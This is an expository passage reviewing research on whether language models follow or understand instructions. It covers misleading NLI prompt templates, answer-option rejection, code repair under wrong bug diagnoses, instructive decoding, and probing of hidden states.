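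The researchers tried three versions. One warned that the right answer might be missing, one gave no hint, and one told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong. The table shows the percentage of addition questions on which each model rejected both options, along with its accuracy when one option was right.

| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to choose | Accuracy with a right option |
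|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.27 | 64.54 | 57.27 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, pretrained only | 100 | 99 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, after further training | 53 | 16 | 16 | 89.09 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell that the options were wrong, since it said so 99% of the time when warned. Without the warning, it followed the instruction and picked one. Whether that is a failure depends on what the user wanted. When the prompt tells the model to choose regardless, picking an option seems right, and Llama 3.1 405B disobeyed that clear instruction 91.5% of the time.

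Further training made Qwen2-Math much less likely to reject the options. This suggests that such training can teach a model to choose a permitted answer even when none is right, but it doesn't always do so. A DeepSeek mathematics model rejected the options 92% of the time before instruction tuning and 12% after it, but 100% after later training on human preferences. Llama 3.1 405B's score also depended on how the instruction to answer only A or B was worded. It averaged 80% over six versions, almost double its score with the original.

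Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three trick questions with no valid option. They report that over 80% of the participants struggled with the trick questions, but their other figures contradict this. Participants spotted an average of 2.02 of the three, and 14 people spotted none. The other 36 therefore spotted 101 of a possible 108 in total, so at least 29 people spotted all three, and at most 21 (42% of the participants) missed any.

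### Following a wrong diagnosis

The harm from obedience is easier to see in programming, where tests show whether the code works. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs. Each model tried to repair every program with a correct diagnosis of the bug, with a confident and specific but wrong one, and with none. In one program, a misspelled method name caused a crash, but the wrong diagnosis attributed it to the code that handles right turns. A model that followed this diagnosis rewrote the turning code and left the misspelling in place.

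The pass rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Repaired with correct diagnosis (%) | Repaired with wrong diagnosis (%) | Programs repaired only with the correct one | Programs repaired only with the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3 | 85.3 | 68 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1 | 60.0 | 175 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 65.6 | 147 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6 | 56.1 | 187 | 23 |
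| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8 | 58.2 | 118 | 34 |

For every model, far more programs worked only with the correct diagnosis than worked only with the wrong one. Some of that difference arises because a correct diagnosis helps, so it is better to compare the wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis. Jaiswal and colleagues report that the three open models, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

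They call this behaviour "Blind Obedience", which overstates it. Even with a wrong diagnosis, every model repaired more than half of the programs, and GPT-5.3 Codex repaired 85%. In most cases the models must have fixed the real bug despite the diagnosis.

The researchers also showed each model the faulty program and the wrong diagnosis, and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models mostly said it did not. This suggests that they could often recognise a bad diagnosis and followed it anyway. But the researchers asked only about wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have done just as well. The test would need to include correct diagnoses to show that the models could tell the difference.

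The models did this with little or no reasoning. In a separate test without any diagnosis, more reasoning did not improve the repairs, but answers were limited to 5,000 tokens, and most models used them all before writing any code. It is therefore unclear whether a model with enough tokens to reason would recognize a wrong diagnosis and ignore it.

### How much has changed since 2022?

The measure that Jang and colleagues used in 2022 allows a rough comparison with the Qwen3.5 models. It averages a model's accuracy under the ordinary prompt with how often it gives a wrong answer, as instructed, under the negated one. A model that ignores the negation or guesses scores 50%. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the published Qwen3.5 scores work out to 54% for the 0.8B model, 52% for the 2B, 79% for the 4B, 87% for the 9B and 98% for the 27B.

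By this measure, the smallest models of 2026 perform about as well as GPT-3 did in 2022, and the 27B model scores close to the maximum. The datasets and scoring differ, but those differences would not easily explain a gap between 50% and 98%. In 2022, larger models were worse than smaller ones at giving wrong answers on request, whereas in the Qwen3.5 family they are generally much better.

Size alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-3 had more than six times as many parameters as the largest of these Qwen3.5 models. The 9B model is also smaller than T0 11B, which did badly with negated prompts. Something in the newer training must be responsible. Training that rewards models for meeting unusual constraints is one plausible cause, but Farajidizaji and Raina did not investigate this and tested only one family of models.

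The change is less certain for the original misleading prompts. GPT-4 already followed many of them in the comparison with people, though not reliably. None of the newer studies tests a leading 2026 model on those NLI templates. An instruction to choose an incorrect option leaves little doubt about what the user wants, but a model might still answer a different question when it sees a bare question about grammar between two news sentences.

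## Does a right answer under a wrong instruction show that the instruction was not understood?

A right answer under a wrong instruction does not by itself show that the model failed to understand the instruction. If a prompt asks about grammar and the model answers the NLI question instead, it has not followed the prompt, provided the two questions have different answers. But it might have failed to interpret the question, been unable to judge grammar, or interpreted the question correctly and defaulted to NLI anyway. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes, so some researchers have examined the probabilities and internal states behind a model's answers.

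### The argument in steps

Webson and Pavlick reason roughly as follows:

1. A person who understands the instruction for a fairly easy task does it better than someone who gets a misleading instruction, an irrelevant remark or no instruction.
2. If a model understands prompts as people do, its scores should show the same gaps.
3. Most models do about as well with at least one kind of bad template as with proper instructions.
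4. There is therefore serious doubt that these models understand prompts as people do.

Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that accuracy cannot directly measure understanding, and the conclusion is only about whether models resemble people. Good scores with irrelevant templates no longer support that conclusion, because people also do well with them, but good scores with misleading templates still can.

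Webson and Pavlick call a performance gap between the kinds of template "necessary—but not sufficient" for understanding, because a model could produce one by reacting to something superficial, such as a missing question mark. T0++ meets the necessary condition, since it did significantly better with proper instructions than with all four other kinds of template. The evidence against its understanding the instructions comes from individual templates, above all the one about grammar.

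Webson and colleagues later defended this use of individual templates against the arithmetic experiment in which misleading phrases did badly. They argued that if bad prompts work well on many tasks, models are not using prompts as people do, even if other bad prompts work badly. This goes too far, because the proportion of bad prompts that work well matters. A model that followed nine misleading instructions out of ten would be at least as reliable in following them as the people in their study, who answered at most 74% of the misleading control questions correctly.

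### Can the model do both tasks?

A person could understand an instruction perfectly and still score the same with any template because the task is too hard. Webson and Pavlick call this a lack of competence. This is mainly why they relied on few-shot results for models without instruction tuning.

If models only use shortcuts and never work out entailment, the meaning of an NLI instruction might start to matter once they could do the task properly. Webson and Pavlick cite their HANS results in reply. They also say that this depends on how well any behavioural test can measure language understanding, which they leave open.

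These replies are about whether a model can do NLI, but to follow a misleading prompt, it must also be able to do the task in the prompt. A model that cannot judge grammar might do NLI instead. Webson and colleagues tested their human participants on both kinds of task, but describe no such check for the models.

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) scored ability and instruction-following separately. They measured how often a model's answer was correct and how often it was at least the right type of answer for the instruction. If the instruction asks for an animal's typical colour, a model that says flamingos are green is wrong but has followed the instruction.

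### Understanding without obeying

A model might also understand an instruction but not act on it, which Webson and Pavlick call a lack of compliance. They reply that a model that ignored its prompts would do equally well with every kind of template. But their models learned faster with instructive and irrelevant templates than with misleading and null ones. The zero-shot scores support this reply, since T0++ scored from 48% to 78% with the extremely misleading templates.

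A more careful objection is that models do process the prompt, but learn to use shortcuts in the data more easily than they learn to follow the instruction. Webson and Pavlick answer that they trained the models on the same examples under every template, so the same shortcuts were available each time and cannot alone explain why some templates worked better than others. They suggest that features of the prompt and the data interact. For example, removing punctuation hurt two of the models with irrelevant templates but not with instructive ones. The meaning of an instruction might affect which patterns a model learns, even if the model does not interpret the instruction as a person would.

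This rules out a model that is unaffected by its prompt. But a model could understand the question about grammar and still do NLI because training has made that response stronger, and its accuracy would be the same as if it had misunderstood the question.

### Could the model be guessing what the researcher wants?

A cooperative reader may answer the question the writer probably meant. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) applies this idea, from the philosopher Paul Grice, to language models. Some of the students who saw one grammatical sentence after another decided that the researchers must be asking about something other than grammar. Perhaps T0++ also treated the grammar question as a mistake.

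T0++'s other scores don't fit this explanation well. A cooperative reader should be most willing to replace a pointless question, such as whether an English text is French. Yet T0++ scored only 48% on NLI when the prompt asked that question, and 76% when it asked for a paraphrase judgement, which is a sensible request for two related sentences.

### What might the model have written?

Rank classification creates a different problem, because it compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", even when the model might have written something else. Suppose that T0++, given the grammar template, assigned a probability of 0.90 to "grammatical", 0.02 to "no" and 0.01 to "yes" (the numbers are invented). If it could write freely, it would most likely answer the grammar question, but the scorer would record "no" because "no" is more probable than "yes". If the relative probability of "yes" and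 "no" depended on entailment, the model would get a good NLI score even though its most probable answer followed the instruction.

This is possible for T0++. When Kung and Peng let T0 write freely on other tasks, about a third of its answers were not in a permitted form. But that possibility doesn't explain the later results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote their own answers after being told to use only "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 still gave the NLI answer to all five items that asked whether two texts had the same meaning.

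### When are two scores the same?

Finding no statistically significant difference between a few templates is weak evidence that they perform the same, so Webson and Pavlick rely on how small the gaps are. We can calculate 95% confidence intervals from the scores in their appendix to check how precisely they measured those gaps.

T0 3B scored 0.4 points higher with instructive templates than with moderately misleading ones (interval −2.8 to 3.6), so a large gap is unlikely. For T0 11B, the difference is 4.7 points (interval −0.2 to 9.6), so the scores are compatible with anything from almost no gap to one of nearly 10 points. These intervals treat the templates as a random sample of possible wordings, which is only roughly true.

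To show that two kinds of template are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap to treat as no difference, then test enough templates to rule out a larger one. The conflicting-label design avoids this problem because following the instruction and doing NLI lead to opposite answers, not just different averages.

### Are zero-shot tests fair to language models?

Andrew Lampinen's objection to zero-shot tests, from a 2022 paper on nested grammatical structures, implies that such tests may underestimate what language models can do. As Webson and colleagues report the argument, a pretrained model given only a question might continue with a blank line for someone to fill in, a joke about the question, or rambling. Any of these could be a good prediction of the next words on a web page, so none would show that the model couldn't answer.

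Webson and colleagues respond that they tested only instruction-tuned models, which have learned to answer questions directly. They agree that few-shot tests are probably better for finding out what a model can do, although the examples have effects of their own. But they don't think researchers should disregard zero-shot results, because others had found similar insensitivity to instructions on different tasks. They cite work in which incoherent prompts did well with InstructGPT on 12 datasets and with GPT-2 on five.

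The fairer test depends on what the researcher wants to know. Solved NLI examples help show whether a model can do NLI, but they also reveal to the model that NLI is the task being scored. A model that then does NLI under a grammar prompt may have learned to do so from the examples, as some of the students did from feedback. A better compromise might be to give the model practice items with various instructions, each answered according to its instruction. These would show the model how to respond without suggesting that it should ignore the next instruction.

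### A definition that experiments can test

A workable definition is that a model follows an instruction to the extent that, when the instruction's meaning changes, its output changes to what the new instruction calls for. A change in output alone is not enough, because T0++'s score changed a great deal when the prompt asked about French, but that could have been confusion. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning should also leave a correct answer correct.

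For an input *x*, let *f*(*I*, *x*) be the model's answer under instruction *I*, and *a*(*I*, *x*) the right answer to that instruction. Choose a second instruction *J* with a different right answer for the same input. One measure of following is then

*P*( *f*(*I*, *x*) = *a*(*I*, *x*) and *f*(*J*, *x*) = *a*(*J*, *x*) ),

the share of inputs for which the model gets both answers right. With the two Iraq headlines, for example, it would have to say "no" when asked whether the first supports the second, and "yes" when asked whether the second is grammatical. On yes/no questions like these, a perfect follower scores 100%, a model that always does NLI scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 25%.

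Research on self-driving cars shows why both answers should count. *Language2Drive* (2026) tested driving models with opposed instructions. In many cases, a model carried out one instruction but not its opposite, and some opposed instructions barely changed the car's path. If a car turns left when told to, that is little evidence that it follows instructions unless it also turns right when told to. The researchers suggest that training may be the cause, because a model that sees each scene with a single expert route and an instruction describing it can learn the route from the scene without using the words. They say controlled comparisons are still needed to confirm this.

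The table shows the NLI scores we would expect from four kinds of respondent given a yes/no prompt for a task other than NLI. We assume that all four can do NLI, and that the one who can't do the requested task answers at random.

| Design | Follows the instruction | Does NLI anyway | Can do both tasks but guesses | Cannot do the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | Near 50% for most templates | High | Near 50% | Near 50% |
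| Conflicting labels | Near 0% | Near 100% | Near 50% | Near 50% |
| Conflicting labels, plus a separate test of each task | Near 0%, passes both tests | Near 100%, passes both tests | Near 50%, passes both tests | Near 50%, fails the test of the requested task |

Only the last design separates all four. It would also identify a model that does NLI because it cannot do the requested task, since such a model would score near 100% but fail the separate test. The failure rate that Farajidizaji and Raina use partly accounts for this, because it counts only items that the model solves under the ordinary instruction.

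The definition leaves out understanding because a person can understand an order and refuse to follow it. The same distinction should apply to models.

### Comparing predictions under good and bad instructions

A model's answer can hide how much the instruction affected its probabilities. Instructive Decoding, a method that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, developed to improve models' answers, makes use of this hidden effect. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real instruction and once with a "noisy" one. The method then picks the token

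*y*ₜ = argmax softmax( *z*ₜ − ε *z̃*ₜ ),

where *z*ₜ contains the scores under the real instruction, *z̃*ₜ contains those under the noisy one, and ε is usually 0.3. Softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.8 under the real instruction, and that they score 3.0 and 1.0 with no instruction. Ordinary decoding picks "yes". Instructive Decoding subtracts 0.3 times the no-instruction scores, which gives "yes" 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 and "no" 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, so it picks "no". The real instruction had shifted the scores toward "no", but not enough to overcome the lead that "yes" had without an instruction.

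If the instruction had no effect on the scores, *z*ₜ and *z̃*ₜ would be equal. Subtracting 30% of every score would then leave their order unchanged, so the method would do nothing. An improvement therefore shows that the instruction affected the model's predictions, even where it did not determine the answer.

Kim and colleagues tried four kinds of noisy instruction on 119 tasks that the models had not trained on. They cut and shuffled the original instruction, removed it, replaced it with random words, or told the model to "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." The table gives Rouge-L scores, which measure word overlap.

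| Model | Ordinary decoding | No instruction as noise | Random words as noise | "Opposite" as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct 3B | 45.36 | 46.35 | 46.46 | 46.69 |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | 46.01 | 47.29 | 47.26 | 47.43 |
| T0 3B | 26.58 | 29.33 | 29.49 | 29.46 |
| Alpaca 7B | 23.61 | 31.21 | 30.93 | 31.38 |

T0 3B gained almost 3 points, although it was the model whose NLI scores depended least on whether the template was misleading. So instructions did affect its predictions on these tasks. But the gain was almost the same whether the noise was an order to do the opposite, random words or nothing at all, so it doesn't show that T0 3B understood the order.

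Kim and colleagues found that the more damage a noisy instruction did when used alone, the more it tended to help when subtracted. Tk-Instruct also often defaulted to one label, such as "True", and subtraction made its answers more balanced. Part of the improvement may therefore come from cancelling a fixed preference for certain words. Subtraction did not improve every task. A version of LLaMA tuned on the same collection as Tk-Instruct gained 1.4 points overall with "opposite" noise but lost almost 9 on word analogies.

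They also separately measured label adherence, which is whether an answer is one of the permitted labels, and label coherence, which is whether it means the same as the correct label. Exact matching combines the two. If the correct label is "True", the answer "Correct" is coherent but not adherent, while "False" is adherent but not coherent. These measures could help show whether a model given a misleading prompt did the wrong task or only used the wrong words.

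### How models represent instructions

Interpretability researchers look for instructions in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover information from these states, such as which task the prompt describes. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the states and see whether the answer changes.

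Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, swapped hidden states between paired prompts in three Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts in each pair differed only in a word or so of the instruction. In one pair, both prompts list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asks for the glyph and the other for the fruit. The researchers replaced the hidden state for "glyph" in one run with the state for "fruit" from the other. In the early layers, swaps like this often changed the answer to the one the other prompt asked for. After a certain layer they hardly ever did, presumably because the model had already passed the information on.

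As a control, they swapped the states of words in the listed facts. This never changed an answer, but it couldn't have, because Llama models process text from left to right and the facts came before the instruction, so the swapped states were identical. The main result still shows that the instruction word helped to cause the answer, but the tasks were very simple. Matching "fruit" to a list that contains "fruit" is much easier than telling a question about paraphrase from one about entailment.

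Bigoulaeva and colleagues used less literal instructions with OLMo-2 models. For example, the instruction determined whether the model had to give an adjective's comparative or its antonym. They saved the hidden state at the end of the instruction, then gave the model the adjective with a meaningless filler in place of the instruction. Inserting the saved state moved the correct answer up the model's ranking. Inserting states from two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so tests of one layer at a time may underestimate how much an instruction matters.

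A probe could identify the task from these states with over 98% accuracy both before and after instruction tuning, even when the researchers reworded the instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already distinguish between instructions, but need tuning before an instruction can determine how they process the query. The evidence for tuning's role is weaker, because it comes from tracing attention patterns in 1-billion-parameter models. Inserting the saved states also had some effect in untuned models.

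Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, replaced the written instruction with a stored one. They found the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to following an instruction, and added up their average outputs. When they inserted the sum into a model that received only a query, such as the name of a country, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, identified internal features tied to particular instructions and used them to steer a model's output.

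Davidson and colleagues repeated the search with solved examples in place of instructions. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, only seven of the 20 most important heads were the same as those found with instructions, and in the 8-billion-parameter models only four were. This matters for the dispute about fairness because it suggests that models use partly different mechanisms in few-shot tests, and that these tests cannot simply replace zero-shot tests of instructions.

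### Represented but not acted on

In these experiments, the instruction usually influenced the answer. A model can also represent what someone wants without acting on it. Kwon gave six open models messages in which a person shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The messages end identically, but an earlier clause shows whether the person wants recognition or criticism. A probe distinguished the two kinds of message perfectly in all six models, including for wordings it had not been trained on.

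Three of the models often offered feedback when the person only wanted recognition, respecting that wish in 57–65% of their replies. Kwon raised the figure to 85–98% by adding to the models' hidden states a direction closely related to the represented wish. The models evidently had the information but did not fully use it. At full strength, however, the intervention could override an explicit request for criticism.

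Robot-control models can fail in a similar way. According to *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), models that did not follow an instruction still represented the requested target correctly, but the signal was too weak to overcome a preference learned in training. The researchers report redirecting the models towards that target by either strengthening the signal or shifting the preference.

A model that performs well without an instruction may still use one when given it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes this point about robots that can recover much of their behaviour from vision alone. Changing the instruction can still affect the computation inside the model, even if the robot completes the task either way. Similarly, T0 11B beat chance with null templates but did significantly better with proper instructions, so something in those instructions helped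 it.

A model may also represent an instruction that is not meant to show in its output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers told Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to think about a word, the models represented the word internally, but the representation faded by the final layer and had effectively no effect on what they wrote. The models did not necessarily fail to follow the instruction, since thinking about a word does not require mentioning it.

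None of these studies examined the internal activations of T0++ as it answered a misleading NLI prompt. They make it more plausible that a model could represent a question about paraphrase and still do NLI, but they don't show that T0++ did. To find out, researchers could train a probe to identify the requested task from the activations, then strengthen the signal it finds and see whether the model switches to that task.

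### The risk to users

A user faces the same practical problem whether the model misunderstood the instruction or failed to act on it. Webson and Pavlick warn that prompts make models accessible to people without technical training, who may wrongly believe that a model understands and follows their instructions. They think this false belief can do more harm than having no instructions. For example, an editor might ask whether one sentence is a fair paraphrase of another and get a "yes" that only means the second sentence is true if the first one is. The answer looks like a reply to the editor's question, so the editor has no reason to doubt it.
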